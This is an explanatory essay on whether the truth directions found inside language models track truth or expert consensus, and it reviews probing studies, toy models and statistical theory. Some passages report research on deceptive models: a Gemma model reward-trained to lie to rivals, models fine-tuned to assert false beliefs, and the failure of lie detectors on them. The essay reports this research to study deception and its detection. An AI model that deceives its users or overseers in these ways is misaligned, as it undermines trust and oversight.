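# Do language models represent truth, or what the best-informed writer believes?

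## Two readings of a model's internal truth variable

Developers train large language models to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. This training favours agreement with what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Researchers have nevertheless found quantities inside these models that separate true statements from false ones. Most of their measurements fit either of two readings. Such a quantity may represent the model's own estimate of whether a statement is true, or it may represent whether the best-informed writer on the subject would assert it. "Paris is in France" would count as true on both readings, but the readings can disagree about a statement that the experts have got wrong.

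### From next words to a truth direction

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model works. The model turns each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) into a list of numbers, which passes through many layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms the numbers at each position. From the last position in the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. During pre-training, developers feed in the opening of a passage, compare the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the model slightly to make that token more probable. No step in this procedure checks whether the text is true.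 A later phase, fine-tuning, commonly pushes the model toward answers that human raters prefer.

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and anyone with a copy of the model can record them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations, with no access to the text itself. To build a truth probe, researchers run hundreds of statements labeled true or false through the model, record the activations at the end of each statement, and fit a rule that separates the true statements from the false ones. The rule is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction".

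Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the best-known demonstration. They ran plain statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers through the language model LLaMA-13B. Probes trained only on numerical comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 92% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then gave the model a list of statements marked TRUE or FALSE, with the last one unmarked, and subtracted the truth direction from the model's activations while it processed that last statement. In the most effective version, the average prediction for true statements changed from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92% probability. So the model's later computation depends on something that lies along this direction.

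Two mundane explanations of the finding do not hold up. The probe might have created the pattern itself, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the probing on Llama-3.1-8B with its trained weights replaced by random ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one. The direction also does not just measure how probable a piece of text is. LLaMA-13B's most probable continuation of "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text were generally poor at telling true from false.

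Wording is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since a statement's phrasing can reveal its label. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared four influential probing claims, one of them about truth, with what the input text alone predicts. Some claims held up, while the text largely explained others. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations counts against wording as the explanation here, because the two sets share almost none.

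When Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when judging a statement requires working out intermediate results. For recalled facts, then, capable models do have an internal variable that separates true statements from false ones, but high probe accuracy does not establish whether it represents truth or what the best-informed writer believes.

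### The two quantities

Let p be a statement, and let E be all the evidence the model has, meaning whatever training has left in its parameters together with the text of the prompt. The two readings correspond to two probabilities:

T(p) = the probability that p is true, given E

S(p) = the probability that the most reliable writer on the matter would assert p, given E

A Truth variable is an internal quantity that stands for T, and a Source variable is one that stands for S.

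T is an estimate, so it can be wrong. A model trained on misleading texts can have a T near 1 for a falsehood, just as a careful juror can convict an innocent person if the forged evidence is good enough. A false statement with a high T therefore refutes the truth reading only if the model's evidence indicated that the statement was false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of how researchers train probes, which is that the labels record the facts, and these may not match what the model knows. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to classify the statement.

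Elementary probability ties the two quantities together. Write a for the probability that p is true if the writer asserts it, and b for the probability that p is true if the writer does not, both given E. Then

T(p) = a × S(p) + b × (1 − S(p))

If the evidence indicates that the writer is infallible and never silent, a is 1, b is 0, and T equals S. With invented figures of 0.99 for S, 0.98 for a and 0.5 for b, T is about 0.975, and no probe in use could tell it apart from S. If new evidence that the writer is wrong about p then lowers a to 0.10, T falls to about 0.10. S stays at 0.99, because the writer has not seen the new evidence and would still assert p. The gap between T and S therefore depends on how much reason the model has to doubt the writer.

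T and S also differ because a writer can decline to assert both a claim and its negation. T(p) and T(not p) must add up to 1, but S(p) and S(not p) need not. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. T should be about 0.5 for that claim and for its negation, while S should be close to zero for both, since no competent astronomer would assert either.

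### Who the most reliable writer is

The phrase "most reliable writer" is slippery, and much depends on how one pins it down.

"The best-informed writer" could mean an actual author, the single person or publication in the training text whose statements are most often true. Any such author has gaps in their knowledge and makes some errors of their own, so a model could often do better by drawing on someone else. In this form, the source reading is a strong claim that is easy to test and probably wrong.

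A more plausible candidate is a different specialist for each topic, such as a cardiologist for hearts or a medievalist for charters. Since leading specialists agree on most of what they assert, this is in effect expert consensus, which excludes any one specialist's slips. It still differs from the truth where specialists share a mistake, which is a coherent error, and where they say nothing. Because this version of the Source variable is hard to tell from a Truth variable but differs from it in substance, it is the version meant here unless otherwise specified.

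Alternatively, the writer could be an ideal one who knows everything and asserts exactly what is true. Then a is 1 and b is 0 by definition, so S and T are the same quantity.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) adds another candidate, describing the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. The majority can repeat a popular myth that every specialist rejects, so such a variable would differ from both T and S.

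### Four kinds of statement

A statement is true or false, and the best writer asserts it or denies it. Leaving silence aside, that makes four cells.

| | The best writer asserts it | The best writer denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Paris is in France." | "Humans have 46 chromosomes," before 1955 |
| **False** | "Humans have 48 chromosomes," before 1955 | "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." |

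The chromosome entries come from a real mistake. According to *1955*, a short history from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the accepted number of human chromosomes had been 48 for some 30 years when Joe Hin Tjio began looking at cells from human embryonic lung tissue late in 1955 and found 46. The magazine Distillations reports that he went on to count the chromosomes in more than 250 cells before concluding that all the textbooks were wrong, as was Theophilus Painter, the authority behind the old figure.

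A statement in one of these two cells separates the readings only if the model has evidence that should outweigh the textbooks, such as raw counts in the case of "48". A model trained only on the textbooks of 1940 should have a high T for "48", because its evidence supports 48, and a high S as well. Present-day entries are also hard to find, because anyone who could show that the experts are wrong about p would become the best writer on p by publishing the demonstration, and the statement would move to a cell where truth and assertion agree.

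The statements researchers use fall almost entirely in the Paris and Zagreb cells. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs to be simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial, and they acknowledge that researchers cannot use such statements to distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or from "believed by educated people". Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this is hard to avoid because test items must be labeled, which requires settled answers. This rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and most claims about the future. Among settled claims, truth coincides with many other properties, including acceptance by the scientific community.

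Better test sets can reveal some confounds of this sort. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on sentences without the word "not", but that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negated sentences were added. Negated sentences are easy to write, but it is harder to write a sentence that the scientific community accepts and the experimenter knows to be false.

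Screening can narrow the set of questions further. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted answer. This was reasonable for testing whether probes recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a character. But it also removes any question on which the model might have rejected a mistake in the answer key.

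Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a small game to show what such agreement does to a probe. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to a speaker who claims to be an ally but report its opposite to a rival. On the ally trials, "the true bit" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label, so a probe fitted to those trials is equally a probe for either, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On the rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the called-for answer must add up to exactly 1. With a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reward training to deceive rivals every time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

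The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so the experiment is weak evidence about anything one would call belief. But the same reasoning applies to T and S. Ordinary test statements are like the ally trials because T and S agree on them, so even a perfect score on a million of them would be consistent with both readings. Telling the two readings apart requires labelled cases where T and S disagree.

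### Ignorance for now and ignorance for good

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes transient from permanent underdetermination. If a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, the total rules out six oranges but fits one orange and eight apples as well as it fits two oranges and six apples. This case is transient because looking in the bag would settle it. Newton's physics provides a permanent case. Its laws predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no possible evidence could favour one over the other.

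No experiment could distinguish T from the idealised writer's S, because there is no difference left to detect. T and expert consensus do seem distinguishable, since they have different values for some statements. An experimenter who found or constructed such statements could in principle test which of the two the model represents, provided the model had evidence about the statements and the experimenter had labels for them. Whether anyone can do this in practice depends on the particular experiment.

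Any claim that the two readings can never be told apart also has to specify which evidence it counts. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that observations may later distinguish two theories that none can distinguish today, because new instruments change what people can observe. Probes and interventions are such instruments. Two models with identical answers to every question could still differ in their activations, so a proof that text alone cannot separate the readings would not show that nothing can. The source reading is a specific rival theory, and a fairly natural one for a system trained to predict what people write, so underdetermination is a concern here even for the many philosophers who refuse to worry about it until somebody produces a serious rival.

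### When the model knows more than the writers

In 2022, Collin Burns, who had just introduced a method for finding truth-like features without labels by using their logical consistency, guessed which reading was right. Burns thought that language models of the time represented only one such feature, very roughly "what a human would say is true". Future models with superhuman knowledge might also represent what they themselves think is true. Burns reasoned that representing human opinion helps a model predict human text. But if a much stronger model meets a run of very hard questions, all answered correctly, human opinion no longer supplies the next answer, so the model has to represent what is correct to predict it.

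Burns's "human" is vaguer than the most reliable writer, and a Source variable in the expert sense is a stronger competitor to truth than ordinary opinion would be. In the discussion that followed, Burns estimated a chance of perhaps 75 to 80% that superhuman models would represent the truth of such statements. Most of that estimate depended on allowing that developers might first have to adjust the prompt or the training. One worry was that a model's best knowledge might never connect to sentences at all, just as a game-playing program can have concepts of the board that no sentence expresses. In that case, a probe on sentences would find neither variable for the hardest questions. Burns also sketched a way to tell the two features apart if both exist.

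In 2022, a model that knew something no writer knew was a thought experiment, but there is now a real example. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Fortune (2026) reports that a check in Lean, a language in which computers verify proofs, followed almost immediately. Mathematicians believed the conjecture but had not proved it, so a careful specialist would not have asserted it, and this counts as a case where the best-informed writer is silent.

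The Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closer to the "48 chromosomes" cell. It holds that the worst-case time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Computer scientists built on it for nearly three decades, but it is false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. According to a Chinese news report (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*), Russell Impagliazzo, one of the hypothesis's two proposers, found the first version of the refutation completely unreadable. Impagliazzo and others had to rewrite it before publication.

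Neither result shows which variable the model carried. A long search can turn up a counterexample, and a computer can confirm it, even if the model never internally represents the sentence stating the conjecture as true or false. But T and S can now differ on statements where no human writer can yet correct the model.

That matters most to people who hope to use probes as lie detectors. Current detectors are unreliable even when a model's beliefs can be verified. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they verifiably believed. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie, and Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Suppose a later probe works perfectly on every fact people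 can check. If it reads a Source variable, it will still flag a correct new theorem as a lie wherever the experts had it wrong, and it will pass a model that repeats the experts' mistake against its own evidence. Testing the probe on familiar facts would not reveal either failure.

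## How predicting text produces a variable that tracks truth

Pre-training doesn't label sentences as true or false, so it is not obvious why a model would learn to distinguish them. The leading explanation is that writers who get one thing wrong tend to get other things wrong too, so the accuracy of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. Researchers have tested this explanation in small artificial worlds where they decide every fact. The details of those worlds determine whether the resulting variable could track truth, the reliability of writers, or neither.

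### Falsehoods in clusters

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues proposed the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*: in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In their example, a web page opens by calling the moon landing a hoax, so a good predictor should raise the probability that the page will go on to call the Earth flat.

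A test of this on real text used a collection of articles in which annotators had marked each mention of an event as a fact, a possibility or something that did not happen. Of 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". Both members of a pair from the same article were certain-false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected if such mentions fell at random. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more from article to article than chance would produce.

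These figures support the hypothesis less than they seem to. In *MAVEN-Fact*, which introduced the collection, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain that annotators judged each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" therefore means that the article reports that the event did not happen. An accurate account of a failed coup may contain several such events and no false statements. So the count shows that reports of things not happening cluster together, but not that writers' errors do. The articles are Wikipedia entries from an older dataset, *MAVEN* (2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news.

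A model's behaviour is better evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after true or false sentences of the same kind. The probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. We would expect this from a model trained on text in which falsehoods cluster. The result is not conclusive, because the model may just have continued a pattern of wrong answers, as it would any other pattern in a prompt.

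### What the hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a dataset in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens, x y x' y', where x and x' are subjects, such as "the capital of France" or "Churchill's nationality", and y and y' are attributes, such as "Paris" or "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, the program that generates the data makes both attributes correct with probability ρ. Otherwise it draws both at random from the full set of attributes. Which of the two it does is a hidden bit that applies to the whole example and never appears in the text.

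Suppose a predictor has memorised every correct attribute, has read x, y and x', and must predict y'. Let ρ be 0.8 and let the number of attributes, n, be large. The predictor is trained to reduce its loss, which for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

If the predictor ignores the hidden bit, it does best by giving g(x') a probability of about 0.8 and spreading the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining attributes. In a true example this costs log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. In a false example it costs about log₂(n/0.2), which is log₂ n + 2.32 bits. A predictor that knows the bit pays nothing in a true example and log₂ n in a false one, where every attribute is equally likely. Knowing the bit therefore saves, on average,

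0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits per prediction.

For any ρ, as n grows without limit, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it equals one bit. It falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and to zero at ρ = 1, because there are then no false examples to detect.

The predictor is not given the bit but can infer it from the first half of the example. If the text gives Paris as the capital of France, the example is almost certainly true, and if it gives Rome, the example must be false. The predictor can make this inference only if it has already memorised the right answer.

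### The comparison inside one layer

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a single attention layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step. Each token has its own coordinate in the network's activations, so one can read directly what the trained weights do. A subject token adds its memorised attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute token adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. If all these weights have size 1, the contributions of a true pair cancel out:

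(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

Those of a false pair do not:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

Four terms remain, so the activation vector is longer after a false pair than after a true one. Normalisation then divides each vector by its length. Because that length is smaller after a true pair, the other components stay larger, including the one that predicts the next attribute. The network therefore predicts that attribute more confidently after a true pair than after a false one.

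The same division creates the truth direction. The component that marks the token's position is identical in true and false examples before normalisation but larger in the true ones afterwards, so a linear probe can tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe on the first attribute could separate true examples from false ones in this network.

So the network detects truth by checking whether the stated attribute matches the memorised one. The memorised attribute, in turn, is whichever one the training text most often gives for that subject. With ρ at 0.8 and 512 attributes, the correct attribute makes up about 80% of what the text states about a subject, while each wrong one makes up about 0.04%. Being correct, being frequent and being what a reliable passage states are the same thing in this world, because its errors are random and never agree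 with each other. Suppose instead that most examples gave the capital of France as Lyon. The same network would memorise Lyon, and its check would then mark Paris as false. (Corpora that mix random and coherent errors are the subject of the next section.)

The hidden bit describes a whole passage, while T and S describe a single statement. A conspiracy site may give the correct date of the moon landing. The passage's reliability is low, but T and S are both high for the date, since it is true and any historian would assert it. In the toy world, an unreliable passage almost never contains a correct statement, because the two attributes in an example are either both correct or both random, and a random one has only a 1 in 512 chance of being correct. The result of the check on the first statement therefore nearly always matches the hidden bit, and we cannot tell which of the two a probe has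 found.

### Facts first, truth later

The check needs a memorised answer to compare with, so one would expect memorisation to come first. In a version where training could adjust every part of the network and ρ was 0.99, the network learned the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. For a long time afterwards, it predicted them with near certainty even when the first half of the example was false. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false. Around the same time, the network became less confident after a false first half.

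Making false examples rarer delayed this second phase, but it still occurred when only one example in a thousand was false. It never occurred when every example was true. These results fit the formula for the saving. The simplest network, whose attention was fixed, however, developed the separation even when trained only on true examples. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a network free to adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair when that pair carries no useful information.

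They also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, a language model that EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training. They gave each copy factual statements to complete, preceded by either true or false statements. They then measured how often the copy completed a statement correctly and how accurately a probe identified whether the preceding statements were true or false.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC for the context |
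|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two curves rise together, with no sudden second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect this is because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. They also did not find that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The incentive they describe may well apply to real models, but the one-layer mechanism is at best one of several possible responses to it.

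Progress in a large model may also be less steady than such a table suggests. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo3 through its training. In one test, they gave the model labelled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Over the course of training, the model switched back and forth between labelling claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that general computations compete for limited capacity with shallower ones that the model learned earlier.

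A probe trained on easy statements might therefore read a third variable, whether a statement sounds true. Testing the probe on hard statements can reveal this, but it doesn't help separate T from S, because astronomers also assert the fact about Mercury.

### Writers who share a persona

An older account, the persona hypothesis, comes from *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). No single source is right about everything, so a model can learn a general notion of truth only by connecting sources that are right about different subjects. Joshi and colleagues suggest that these sources also share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model can then group them into one truthful persona, infer from a prompt which persona is writing, and continue the text as that persona would.

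Under the persona hypothesis, text counts as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in a field accept. The hypothesis therefore explains a model's sensitivity to expert consensus, but it can explain sensitivity to truth only to the extent that the experts are right.

In their first experiment, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe used the model's activations on each question, before the model had written any of the answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, peaked at about 65%, better than random guessing. The prediction could not depend on the answer's content, and the researchers think the probe probably detected the question's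 style or a false assumption in its wording. Such a variable tracks the kind of text that is coming, much as the hidden bit does, rather than the truth of any particular statement.

The second experiment fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated subjects. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10% according to the automatic judge. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions.

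Learning that blood type has no influence on personality teaches a model nothing about the climate, so something general must have changed, but it may not have been a persona. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve its score by answering "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 31%.

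Joshi and colleagues used arithmetic to control what the writers have in common. They invented operators that each have two possible meanings. One operator might mean addition, so that 3 op 2 is 5, or subtraction, so that it is 1. For each operator, they chose one meaning at random and called it true. Each equation in the training text begins with the name of the agent who wrote it. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.

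Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on each of two corpora of equations. One corpus had two agents who were truthful about every operator and two who were untruthful about every operator. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so the corpus still contained true equations but no group of agents was generally truthful. The researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the network's answer would be truthful, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better, and varied less between runs, when the corpus contained a truthful group.

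Another test added agents whose equations used only three of the four operators. When the corpus included a truthful group, the network gave true answers on the fourth operator for agents who had been consistently truthful on the other three, and false answers for agents who had been consistently untruthful. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, apparently because it copied the most similar familiar agent, who was wrong about the fourth operator.

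The most interesting evidence for telling T from S comes from the network's activations at the equals sign, just before it answers. One probe recovered the truthful answer from these activations with 92 to 100% accuracy, and another recovered the untruthful answer with 79 to 96% accuracy. Both worked whether or not the agent was truthful. Control probes, trained to recover the answer to an unrelated operation, reached at most 48%. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one based on who is speaking.

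This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find a Truth variable, because it shows that a network can represent an answer the current writer would not give. There is some evidence that much larger models can do this too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to assert various false claims and found that the model's activations could still favour the true version, to a degree that varied between claims.

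But the arithmetic network cannot determine which of its two answers is true. The experimenters chose the true meaning at random, and in the corpus with two agents on each side, swapping the labels "truthful" and "untruthful" would leave the text statistically unchanged. The network learned that there are two groups of agents and what each would write. A Truth variable would also have to represent which group is right, and this text contains no evidence about that.

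### How sources shape what a model stores

In Ravfogel's account, the model compares a statement with what it has memorised, so the source of the memorised content matters. If training stored every claim equally well regardless of source, the comparison would favour the claims writers repeat most. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), an experiment first released in 2023, showed that how well training stores a claim can depend on its source.

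They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag were always consistent with the question-and-answer pairs, and those with the second tag never were.

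In a second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers about them. All the new definitions agreed with the answers in the later test, so they differed systematically only in their tags. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

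Another version of the experiment used tags that were not always reliable. Tags that carried no information had no effect. When the first tag was right 95% of the time, the model gave more weight to this trusted source than to whether a definition fitted the facts. When asked directly who an alias stood for, it was more likely to repeat a definition that contradicted the facts but had the reliable tag than one that fitted the facts but had the unreliable tag.

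That looks like the effect of a Source variable, but a simpler explanation is possible. In the main experiment, when a definition was wrong, the model never named the person the facts did fit. It may have been unable to work backwards from "a queen who lived in Egypt" to a name, which would leave the definition as its only usable answer.

In a control, definitions carried a third tag that was new to the model. On the direct question, the model absorbed these definitions better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the model had learned mainly to discount the unreliable source rather than to favour the reliable one.

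They also tested whether a linear probe could identify which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's activations as it answered a question about that alias. The probe failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So in the standard case, the source affected how well the model absorbed a fact without leaving a label that a linear probe could read afterwards. One possible explanation is that the first stage leaves the network in a state where a training step on a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions. Measurements of the training steps partly support this.

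The experiment therefore produced a memory that favours some sources over others, rather than a Truth variable or a Source variable. This matters for the two readings because a statement that matches such a memory is both one that trusted sources tend to make and one that a sensible judge with no other evidence would believe.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the result as an inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain facts it meets elsewhere in training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode how recently a model trained on a piece of information, so some of a fact's training history can be read from them.

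Ordinary text has no such tags. Models in training also seldom see two documents on the same subject side by side, which *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gives as one reason they have trouble discarding plainly untrustworthy text. Models do prefer some sources to others, though. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims attributed to different kinds of source. The claims were about invented matters, so the models could not rely on memorised facts to choose between them. Their choices followed a highly consistent ranking of the sources.

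A preference for credible sources is consistent with the truth reading, since anyone trying to work out what is true should prefer them. But when there is reason to doubt a source, T should fall even if S does not.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested how a Gemma and a Qwen model use another predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question when told how often that predictor is right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its answer should have no effect. If it is right 0% of the time, the model should move away from its answer. Both models instead moved towards the suggested answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. The predictor was far from the best-informed writer, and the test measured answers, not internal variables, but the results are some evidence against the assumption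 that models weigh testimony as a good estimator of truth would.

### A passage's reliability and a statement's truth

The co-occurrence and persona accounts most directly explain why a model should track how reliable the current passage is. But the truth probes described in the previous section are trained on single statements with no surrounding passage. Placing the same statement in different contexts shows how much such a probe also responds to the passage.

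In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used school science questions to test how preceding text affects truth probes. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B without any supporting statements, then placed various sentences before the answer that the probe had to judge. Relevant premises moved the probes' output in the right direction, but unrelated premises and even strings of random characters moved it by roughly as much on average. Training the probes on examples that included premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text but did not eliminate it. A probe that appears to track the truth of one statement can therefore also respond to the surrounding text, even when that text gives no information about how reliable the passage is.

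Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a model accepts an earlier sentence as true or relies on its own estimate of whether it is true. They compared premises that the prompt labelled correct with the same premises labelled incorrect. If the model used only its own estimate, the label should make no difference. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B were more sensitive to the label than those of the base version. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model more likely to represent what the prompt asserts as true, even against its own estimate.

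Models may not have a single variable that tracks truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some directions that separate true from false across many kinds of statement and others that work only for some kinds. It also found that post-training rearranges these directions, moving the representation of sycophantic lies, which are told to agree with a user, further from that of other lies. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied models playing historical figures and found that the direction for what people of an era believed is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction.

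An experimenter can separate a passage variable from a statement variable by mixing true and false sentences in one passage, which the toy world's data isn't designed to do. If the probe's output changes with the truth of each sentence, it tracks a statement variable. If the output stays low throughout an unreliable passage, it tracks a passage variable. But the best-informed writer would assert a true sentence even if it appeared on a conspiracy site, so a probe that tracks a statement variable could be tracking either T or S.

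## When the writings of many people reveal what is true

A model can learn to estimate truth separately from the best-informed writer's opinion only if its training text contains enough information to do so. Because this condition concerns only the text, we can study it without looking inside any model. We can treat each document as a report in which a writer asserts or denies a statement, sometimes wrongly, and assume that nobody supplies the correct answers. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly using reports from doctors and survey respondents, and they know a good deal about when it is possible to tell from the reports alone which writers to believe.

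### Grading writers without an answer key

Patient records contain many measurement errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a model that estimates how often each observer errs, even when nobody knows the patient's true condition.

Applied to text, the model puts every statement in one of two hidden classes, true or false, and is therefore called a latent-class model. Let π be the share of statements that are true. Writer i asserts a true statement with probability αᵢ and a false one with probability βᵢ. Once we fix whether a statement is true, the writers' reports are independent, so one writer's mistake about it makes nobody else's mistake more likely. The probability that three writers all assert a statement is then

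π α₁ α₂ α₃ + (1 − π) β₁ β₂ β₃

and every other pattern of assertions and denials has a similar formula. The fitting procedure begins with a guess about which statements are true, such as the majority opinion. It estimates each writer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

The rates at which writers agree with each other determine the answer, so the reasoning is not circular. Suppose half of all statements are true and each writer is equally accurate about true and false ones. For a writer with accuracy a, define m = 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two writers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + m₁m₂)/2.

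Suppose the first writer is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time. A reader who doesn't know this can still observe that the first writer agrees with each of the others on 66% of statements, and that those two agree with each other on 58%. The products m₁m₂ and m₁m₃ must therefore be 0.32, and m₂m₃ must be 0.16, which gives

m₁² = (0.32 × 0.32) / 0.16 = 0.64

So m₁ is 0.8 and the first writer's accuracy is 90%. With only the first two writers, the reader would have a single number, their 66% agreement rate, which fits accuracies of 90% and 70% as well as it fits 78% for both.

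*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives the general result on when a hidden quantity is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data fixes it uniquely under stated assumptions. For two classes and yes-or-no reports, three conditionally independent writers are enough, but two are not. Two writers' reports form four patterns, whose probabilities contain three free numbers, while the model has five unknowns (two for each writer, plus π). With three writers, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns.

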